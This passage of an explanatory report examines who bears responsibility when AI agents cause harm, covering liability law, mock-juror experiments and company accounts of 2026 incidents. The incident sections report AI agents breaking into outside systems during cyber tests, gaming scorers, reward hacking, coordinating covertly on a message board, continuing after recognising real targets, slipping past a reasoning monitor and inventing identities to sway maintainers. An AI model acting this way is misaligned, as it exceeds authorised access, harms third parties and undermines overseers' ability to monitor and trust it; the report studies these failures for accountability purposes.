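Every version would make the company the subject of the shared sentence, which avoids the imbalance in Petersen and Almor's texts. Half of the readers of each version would also learn that testers had seen two similar deletions and that a manager had approved the release anyway. The researchers could then compare the effect of the vocabulary with the effect of disclosing what the company did. Another group would read only the report, to show whether any statement helps the company.

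In all four papers, participants judged a list of parties that already included the company or developer. The list would have reminded anyone who had forgotten about the company, so these studies could hardly detect the forgetting that critics fear. The new experiment should therefore begin with an open question, such as "What should happen now, and who should do it?" Researchers who didn't know which statement a participant had read would then count how often the answers mentioned the company.

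Next, participants could choose two documents from a list that included the agent's log, its permission settings, the test results and the record of the release decision. The limit is appropriate because the critics' argument is about limited attention. If readers of the reform statement mostly chose the agent's log, and readers of the repair statement chose the permission settings, both groups might miss the manager's approval.

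Participants would only then rate the AI, the company and the customer on separate scales for blame, the duty to pay and the duty to prevent another deletion. The two duty scales matter because someone could blame the agent and still expect the company to pay. To measure credit for the fix, the researchers could ask participants how much access to their own files they would now give the agent.

Such an experiment would need far more people than Petersen and Almor had. The company ratings in their study had a standard deviation of about 23 points. With the same spread, a researcher would need about 330 readers per statement to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two statements. Showing that disclosure removes a difference of that size would take six groups of about 660 readers, because each of the three statements would need one group that learned of the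 testers' findings and one that didn't. That is roughly 4,000 people, not counting those who read no statement. The researchers should also decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, so that failing to find a difference could count as evidence that there is no meaningful one.

If the reform statement reduced blame for the company only when the testers' findings were missing, a rule requiring disclosure would do more good than a rule about vocabulary. If it reduced blame even among people who knew about the manager's decision, the critics would have better evidence than they have now. The candle experiment gives some reason to expect that the repair statement might reduce blame just as much.

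In a final stage, all participants would learn that the agent had deleted another customer's files a month later, and would give their ratings again. Reform language might protect a company from blame after the first deletion but offer little protection after the second, because the company had told customers that the agent had learned its lesson. Or participants might decide that the agent could not be reformed, and blame the customer for trusting it again.

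## Whether the law lets a company point to its model

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in 2024.

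The tribunal understood Air Canada to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistake. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, says the tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline to the chatbot's answer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

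The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, although Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result. It was also an easy case, because the airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own policy. It would be harder to decide whether a company was careless at all if its agent did something nobody there had thought of.

### The argument California forbids

California has put the tribunal's answer into a statute, AB 316. According to the business news site PYMNTS, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to civil suits over harm that an AI system allegedly caused. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. An opinion piece in Common Dreams points out that this doesn't make the company automatically liable, since it can still argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault,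 which divides responsibility by percentage among everyone who was careless, including the injured person.

Suppose the customer in the earlier example sued in California over the files the coding agent deleted. The developer's possible arguments would fare as follows.

| The developer's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the files on its own | Barred |
| The customer's own software had already erased them | Allowed, as an argument about causation |
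| No reasonable tester would have expected the deletion | Allowed, as an argument about foreseeability |
| The customer ignored a warning to keep copies | Allowed, as an argument about comparative fault |

A lawyer could fairly easily turn the barred argument into the argument about foreseeability. "The agent acted on its own" becomes "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do", which is close to what Matthias said about machines that learn. But the company would then face questions about its testing. In the example, testers had seen two similar deletions before launch, so the argument should fail once the customer's lawyers obtain the test records.

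The statute also doesn't stop a company from blaming its customer. A developer that can no longer blame its model has more reason to blame whoever clicked "approve", and a court should consider that defense if the person was careless.

Even without such a statute, a company can't easily use its model's autonomy as a defence. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, which argues that autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap in civil law. Matthias's gap concerned blame, but civil law sometimes makes people pay for harm they neither chose nor could have prevented. It can do so whether a court treats the model as a product or as something like an employee.

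### Defective product or wayward employee

Repair language fits most naturally with product liability. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts may consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

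Under these rules, a manufacturer cannot easily defend itself by saying that a defect surprised it. It can generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. Because the test is what anyone could have known, a company gains nothing by having tested its product too little to find the defect.

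However, the Directive has limits that matter for AI agents. It compensates people, not companies, and it covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. It would not have helped a European company in PocketOS's position recover the cost of its deleted business records.

American law is less settled. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. But Dickinson Wright notes that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill (*S. 2937*, 2025), would go further by classifying AI systems as products so that people could bring such claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office.

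Reform language describes an agent that "let a customer down", which brings to mind an employee instead. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent put the employer over the state's 60 per cent threshold for also having to pay the other defendants' shares.

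If courts treated an AI agent the same way, the agent's share of the fault would go to the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues add a policy reason for doing so. If a company had to pay for an employee's mistakes but could blame an AI agent's mistakes on the agent's autonomy, it would have an incentive to replace the employee with the agent.

A company that both trains and runs an agent could therefore be liable either as the maker of a defective product or, by analogy, as the employer of a careless worker. If one company trains the agent and another runs it, the employee comparison would make the deployer liable, while product liability would fall first on the maker. Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to divide the cost by contract or settlement, which assumes that both are big enough to bargain.

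The comparison with employees is only an analogy, because an employer is liable for an employee's *wrong* and a model can't legally commit one. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright argues that this works against companies. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee had abandoned the job for a "frolic of his own", but a tool can't abandon its job. If courts treated models literally as wayward employees, companies might gain an excuse that they don't have while the law treats models as tools.

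Legal scholars have found other uses for agency law without having to assume that the model deserves blame. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses it to explain problems that arise when people delegate work, such as the agent knowing things that the person it serves does not. He warns that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, may work less well on AI. Desai, who wants limits on what agents can do, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that people remain responsible for these systems and that the systems should not become legal persons.

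The word "agent" is a poor guide to who is liable, because it can refer to software or to a company. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) says the definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Contracts made by such a program can bind the company using it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another case that Dickinson Wright describes, the "agent" was a company. A court let a job applicant proceed on the theory that the vendor of an AI hiring tool could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

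### What somebody knew or intended

Criminal law leaves a company more room to point to its model. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and most state versions also require intent or knowledge. As Dickinson Wright explains, an agent that breaks into a server because that was the quickest way to finish its task did not intend anything in the usual legal sense, and the company running it may not have known, in which case no one meant to commit the break-in.

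The gap in such a case comes from the statute's requirement of intent. "The agent found its own way in" sounds like a defence because it denies that any person chose the break-in, but a company that blamed "a fault in our network isolation" would benefit just as much. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reported on a discussion in Washington at which experts warned against attributing criminal intent to a developer just because its agent had done something unlawful. Some offences require only recklessness, which is easier to prove. On civil cases, a former Federal Trade Commission official told the audience, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

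McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies to AI, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove. In one of the pending suits, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law and says the company can't escape the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'".

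A company also has a reason to be careful about how it describes a fix. If it tells customers that its model tends to destroy data, someone suing it may later use the statement to prove that it knew of the danger, as with an owner who says that her dog goes for cyclists. The company's lawyers may therefore be keenest to delete the warning that would be most useful to other businesses.

A rule in American federal courts partly relieves this problem. A claimant can't use a later repair to prove that the company was negligent, or its product defective, at the time of the accident. Without the rule, a company might put off a repair for fear of creating evidence against itself. But if the same failure causes a second accident, the rule doesn't exclude evidence of the first fix from a case about that accident, because the fix came before it.

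A company's description of its model can itself break the law. Consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, and Dickinson Wright counts overstating an AI system's safety among them. "It now respects customers' data" is such a claim if the company has tested the model only on a few standard questions. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive. He wants the court to stop the company from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, and from giving it false human attributes. If he wins, the humanlike wording that critics consider a way to avoid responsibility could make a company liable.

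### The bill from Hawley and Murphy

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to close the gap in hacking law. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer that failed to take reasonable safeguards would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Because "reason to know" is enough, a developer could not easily excuse itself by saying it had skipped the tests. The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offences.

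The bill treats operators, who run an agent, differently. According to MeriTalk's summary, they would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent "that recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". Recklessness is normally a person's state of mind, so if the bill uses those words, a court would have to work out how software can be reckless. Hawley himself attributes recklessness to people. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that companies should be liable "when they design the agents in a reckless fashion" and users when they deploy agents recklessly.

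At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, Hawley said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He complained that companies describe their products as potentially out of control while avoiding responsibility for the harm. MeriTalk's headline describes a bill "to Hold AI Agents Liable", but the bill would hold developers and operators liable.

The bill has not become law. On 18 November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among proposals for the Congress that takes office in January 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. But President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, could veto the bill.

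### Contracts that name the customer

A company doesn't have to blame its model if a contract already makes somebody else responsible. Dickinson Wright describes an unnamed major AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. These terms don't blame the model, but they could shift more of the cost of mistakes to customers than any press release could.

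PYMNTS quotes another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, as saying that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". The firm adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a party that designed or controlled the agent.

Suppose a payroll company connects an AI agent to its records under these terms, and the agent erases the records. Employees who go unpaid never agreed to the terms, so they can still try to sue the developer. The payroll company accepted the terms, so it may have to cover its own losses and whatever it pays the employees, even though it had no say in how the developer trained the model. It should bear some of this cost if it chose the agent's permissions badly. But "solely" covers both a bad choice of permissions and a hidden tendency that only the developer could have found.

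The AI LEAD Act has a part headed "Unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests that its sponsors had such terms in mind. Limiting these terms would help smaller customers most, because they usually have to accept a provider's standard terms or go without the product.

### Where jurors put the machine's share

In American negligence cases, juries often have to divide fault by percentage. An AI system can't be listed on the verdict form, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment to find out how jurors then divide the fault among the parties who are listed.

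They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and taught them three tests for legally relevant fault. Did the party take too little care? Would the harm have happened without it? Could it have foreseen the harm? Each juror then judged two of four cases:

- a fake kidnapping in which scammers cloned a voice
- a harmful weight-loss plan
- an unpublished manuscript that an AI system leaked
- business files that an AI system deleted

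In the first round, jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that the AI system could not bear fault, and redivided it among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both their cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors assigned it fault in nearly 40 per cent of judgments about the manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the deleted files, but in only 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan. As the researchers wrote the cases, the deployer helped cause the harm only in those about the manuscript and the deleted files. Jurors therefore blamed the AI more often in the cases where the company had also contributed, though the cases differed in other ways too.

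Some jurors reasoned much as critics of agentive language fear people will. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately. Another gave the AI 35 per cent for the same deletion but noted that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Jurors' tendency to see AI as humanlike explained little of how much they blamed the machine. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves, and how far those systems could feel pleasure and pain. These ratings had correlations of 0.12 and 0.11 with the fault jurors had given the AI, and neither differed clearly from zero. The measure was brief and concerned everyday systems rather than the ones in the cases, so the result doesn't contradict Joo's finding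 that people blamed an AI more when they saw more of a mind in it. But people can evidently blame a machine without seeing it as very humanlike.

### One juror's numbers

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the user or the victim instead of the deployer. They use two standards to judge whether a juror's blame has leaked. Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take all of the AI's share. Under the proportional measure, the deployer, user and victim should divide it in proportion to the fault each already had. One juror's answers about the leaked manuscript show the difference.

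| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Absolute standard | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Proportional standard | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The proportional figures are each person's first share divided by 85, the total for everyone except the AI, and multiplied by 100, so the victim's 10 becomes 11.8. Against the absolute standard, the juror put 15 extra points on the victim and 10 on the user, a leak of 25 points. Against the proportional standard, the leak was about 13 points to the victim and 4 to the user, or 17 in all. The deployer ended up with less fault than before, although the juror had 15 more points to assign.

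Two other jurors began with the same four numbers. One moved all 15 points to the deployer, so nothing leaked by either measure. The other answered 12, 47 and 41, so 8 points leaked by the absolute measure and none by the proportional one.

Jurors had given the AI some fault in 97 of the judgments that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of these (73 per cent), going only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. The proportional measure excludes two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, because they left no other shares to scale up. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95 (27 per cent).

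The higher figure depends on the view that a deployer should bear all of its AI system's fault. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for that view but don't commit to it, and American courts commonly use proportional shares when a defendant at fault can't pay. The 27 per cent is better evidence that jurors turned against users and victims. But the experiment had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may have changed their minds for reasons other than the AI's removal. The 27 per cent also isn't net of the jurors who gave the deployer more than its proportional share, including the one who moved all 15 points to it.

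The experiment also didn't vary how the cases described the AI, so it can't show that agentive language causes leakage. It shows only that blame placed on a machine may later fall on someone other than the company. A company that encouraged jurors to blame its model might benefit this way even if the court had told them a model can't be at fault.

### Making one defendant pay for all

Leakage costs the victim money. Many states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. If the manuscript's author lost $100,000, the author could recover $75,000 under the first juror's final answer, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had absorbed the AI's share. If each defendant owed only its own part of the $75,000, the deployer would pay $30,000 and the user $45,000. If the user had only $5,000, the author would be left $40,000 short.

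Joint and several liability avoids the shortfall by letting the victim collect the whole $75,000 from either defendant. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for cases where two or more parties deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. The EU's Directive already allows it when several businesses are liable for the same damage.

One objection is that sympathetic jurors might assign a little fault to an innocent company so that the victim could collect from it. A third round of the experiment tested this. Some jurors learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentage of fault could greatly change the payment, while others learned only of rules without such a jump. A calculator showed every juror the dollar result of their percentages.

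Jurors moved a percentage across the critical level in only 10 of the 258 judgments made under a rule with a jump, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules tested had a statistically significant effect by itself, but together they raised the proportion of findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent range 0.3 to 7.6). One juror repeated the same reasons but reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which was just low enough for the victim to receive anything.

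Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would cost small developers more than large ones, since a small company might have to pay for a user's carelessness as well as its own. The proposal also would not have helped in the 23 judgments where blame shifted only to the victim, because joint liability applies only after the court has subtracted the victim's share.

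## How companies explained the AI agent breaches of 2026

Between 21 July and 5 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that its AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In such a test, an agent is supposed to stay inside the test environment and try to break into a practice target, usually to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Developers often switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do.

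The companies explained these similar events in different ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed their explanations within weeks. Each company chose its words knowing facts that the public did not, and nobody measured how readers reacted, so the statements can't show how wording affects blame. They do show which of its own decisions a company disclosed when it used each kind of wording. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced that an offending model had reformed, so these cases are mostly evidence about milder ways of describing a model as an agent.

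### OpenAI's two accounts

Over several days in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private code. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. The wording fits the critics' complaint, because it describes the models finding weaknesses, stealing credentials and looking for answers, while OpenAI's security team discovers the activity and the company reports the flaws. OpenAI did say that it ran the test without its usual filters on hacking, but it wrote that its newer safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" without saying who decided this.

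Five weeks later, OpenAI published a much fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a separate technical report. This time it wrote that "we did not extend" the safeguards to all internal tests. It also disclosed warnings that the first statement had not mentioned. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. According to the technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

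OpenAI listed four kinds of misaligned behaviour behind the breach. The agents cheated to get a better score, kept going when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the breach and found that complex cheating of this kind had increased during the run.

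The choice of test also contributed to the breach. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI had also let some agents work far longer than its public products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

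The August account portrays the AI agents as actors at least as much as the first account does. In it, agents call themselves a "swarm", divide up work and argue about tactics. Yet it reveals much more about OpenAI's conduct, so the improvement came from disclosure rather than from less humanlike language. The description of the swarm also didn't stop journalists from noticing the company's failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on, though one article can't show what most readers noticed.

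### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also let in three outsiders, two from METR (which evaluates AI systems) and one from Redwood Research (which studies AI safety). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

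OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. This affects the fix, because even if the solutions were locked away, an agent that wants to fool the scorer could still look for clues elsewhere.

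The agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would help them cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. This is fairly strong evidence of a tendency that a description of network settings would leave out, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what drives its behaviour.

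The outsiders' review focused on 7 to 13 July, a window set by OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's own report before it came out.

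Outsiders therefore examined what the agents did, while the public had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what its staff did in May and June. OpenAI itself had brought in the external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, who helped validate key findings. Even an independent investigation can have the same problem critics describe if its terms of reference cover the model but not the managers. According to The Decoder, METR has since asked for outside investigators to also examine whether particular training runs caused an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

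### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

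Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. Most of the explanation used the language of repair. It defended the models, saying they "did what their evaluation asked" while believing that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic also listed checks that it and Irregular could have made, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

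The post acknowledged the models' part. It reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real, and that Claude Mythos 5 had gone to great lengths to publish a malicious software package, which 15 real systems then installed. Anthropic said this fell short of ideal behaviour and promised more training. But it was somewhat reassured that the third and newest model, an internal one, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

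In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this diagnosis. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its main evidence was what Claude had said. It now identified two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could do harm.

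The new diagnosis rested partly on experiments. Researchers took the record of an incident, edited the evidence the model saw at one point, and reran the model from there. Clearer signs that the situation was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, the clearer signs should have stopped it. The internal model's restraint was also less reassuring than it had seemed, because that model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

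A monitoring program that read models' reasoning would have made a mistake similar to the company's. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, it raised no alarm because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Anyone who relies on a model's explanation to blame or excuse its conduct could be misled in the same way.

The repair account was accurate about the open connection, and Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented the breaches. But another company that read only the July post could have concluded that closing the connection would deal with the danger, without learning enough about a model that could act recklessly whenever some other barrier failed. This is the best real example so far of the defenders' argument that a company can't warn people about a tendency without naming it.

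In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said that flaws in its training tasks might have contributed to the incidents. During a month-long freeze in April, it had flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its training mix for problems such as opportunities to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed tasks, which then stayed in use.

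To test the effects of flawed tasks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that invited cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree, and the company did not claim to have found the sole cause of the breaches. Its September assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning either. Still, looking for the origin of a model's tendency led the company to examine its own staff's decisions.

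In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic then found an earlier incident, from January, that its first search had missed. A second search of roughly 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

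Some readers of the September assessment evidently preferred the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and added, "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." Anthropic had just stopped vouching that the model believed this. The sentence also names a culprit, but the culprit is the test environment, so it leaves out both the people who configured the test and the model's recklessness.

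### Meta names another company

Meta's explanation was much shorter. A spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access, according to a CNN quote in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said the model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" and that the company was investigating.

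That second statement describes the model as acting, but it explains the model's access in the language of repair and points to another company. This shows that a developer can shift responsibility elsewhere without treating its model as an offender. Meta may have been right about who made the error, but it had chosen Irregular, and it didn't say in the statement whether any of its staff had checked the connection.

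ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular had operated the environments behind both Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures. Anthropic described the error as a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner" and said what it could have done itself. The two errors may have differed in undisclosed ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that two companies using repair language about the same contractor could accept very different amounts of responsibility.

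The public also learned less about the consequences of Meta's breach. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited an unnamed source who said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The public radio station WUWM (2026) carried a report that Meta would not disclose more about what the model had done.

A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) said the incident raised questions about Meta's own containment, its detection of unusual behaviour and its procedures for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Meta could not answer these questions by repeating that Irregular, its contractor, had made a mistake, because they concern decisions that mattered even if Irregular caused the immediate error.

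The accounts differ as follows.

| Account | Doer of the harm | Company decisions named | Main fixes | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | The models | Testing without the usual safeguards | Tighter containment; deactivation of the main model | Advisers; METR and Redwood on the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI, August | The agents | Missing safeguards and monitoring; rewards for cheating; failure to act on warnings | Retraining, containment, monitoring, a training pause, staff moved to safety work | The same, with no independent check of the planned fixes |
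| Anthropic, July | Claude, after a misconfiguration | Failure to verify the connection; too little monitoring | A halt to cyber tests, closer vetting of partners, monitoring, some further training | Talks with METR |
| Anthropic, August and September | Claude, after a misconfiguration | Flawed training tasks; dismissed warnings; inadequate pre-release tests | Retraining, containment, live blocking, rules for partners, pauses in tests and some training | An agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks |
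| Meta, August | A misconfiguration by Irregular, then the model | Use of Irregular | None in the quoted statement | None in the quoted statement |

Staffing changes are harder to compare than they appear in the table. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the breach. Anthropic said it had redirected about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but that work had begun in April, before the company knew about any of the incidents, so it wasn't a response to them.

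### Pausing their own training

Pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that blaming a model's tendencies does not always excuse its developer, since an excused company would have little reason to interrupt its own work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks according to Nolan (2026), and was still holding back its largest planned run when it published its August account. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

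These pauses make sense if training creates dangerous tendencies. The blogger Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". By saying this, the company took on a duty to check what its training produces.

The pauses show that developers can still have work to do when a problem is described in terms of a model's disposition. But they don't prove that this description caused the companies to act. OpenAI said it was also responding to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and both companies were under pressure from politicians and the press. OpenAI also used the time to strengthen its security, which it might have done even if it had blamed only its infrastructure.

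Critics can use the same language to accuse a company. The essay *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames OpenAI for at least three failures in its alignment training, beginning with GPT-4o's sycophancy. It describes what the models learned and holds OpenAI responsible for teaching it.

### What people had told the agents to do

In Ahmed's column, Anil Seth said that Anthropic's agents had just done what people told them. The company's own account in July was much the same. Seth wanted to keep attention on people, while Anthropic was explaining why its models had not been badly misaligned.

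Anthropic's later experiments support this description better for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5. Opus identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus went ahead much less often. It seems to have misunderstood the limits of its instructions and failed to check them. Mythos's behaviour hardly changed when the signs of real harm were clearer.

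Seth's description fits the findings of the UK's AI Security Institute even less well. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. ComplexDiscovery reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, a Mythos 5 agent invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of an open-source project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. It said these risks had appeared "without specific prompting", meaning that nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone.

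The institute had intended the agents to have internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain this case. The episode therefore supports Anthropic's second diagnosis more than its first, because it suggests Mythos 5 could behave badly even when the network was set up as planned. Anthropic has not yet published its own analysis of the case.

OpenAI's records show an even clearer conflict between what agents were told and what they did. One agent reasoned that its task was to attack the practice target and that it should not harm real infrastructure. It paused, but another agent then posted "GO" on the message board. The first agent took this as permission and continued, though no person had given it. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so the instructions alone can't explain why some agents joined.

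Human instructions still matter. Anthropic's test prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the company now asks its partners to state what is out of bounds in every prompt. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access, which may be false. "Without specific prompting" means that nobody asked for deception, but people still chose the prompts and the access, and left out filters. At the AI Security Institute, some of those people worked for the tester, so a sentence that names only the agent can draw attention away from testers as well as developers.

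### After the first fixes

OpenAI's first repair failed within days. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had disrupted an internal service, the company closed the routes they had used and removed their credentials. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board. They were running on a model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board existed, and the repair had not changed what the model learned in that training.

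A better repair might have held, and stopping the test on 27 June would have worked regardless of the model's tendencies. But the security leaders who responded in July did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating with each other, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Describing what the agents tended to do might have helped these leaders more than listing the flaws that made it possible.

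After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack. This stopped that model from doing more harm, but the same training methods could still produce another like it. The company's August plan added training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible, along with stronger isolation and monitoring. Staff must now pause the activity behind any of the most serious alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

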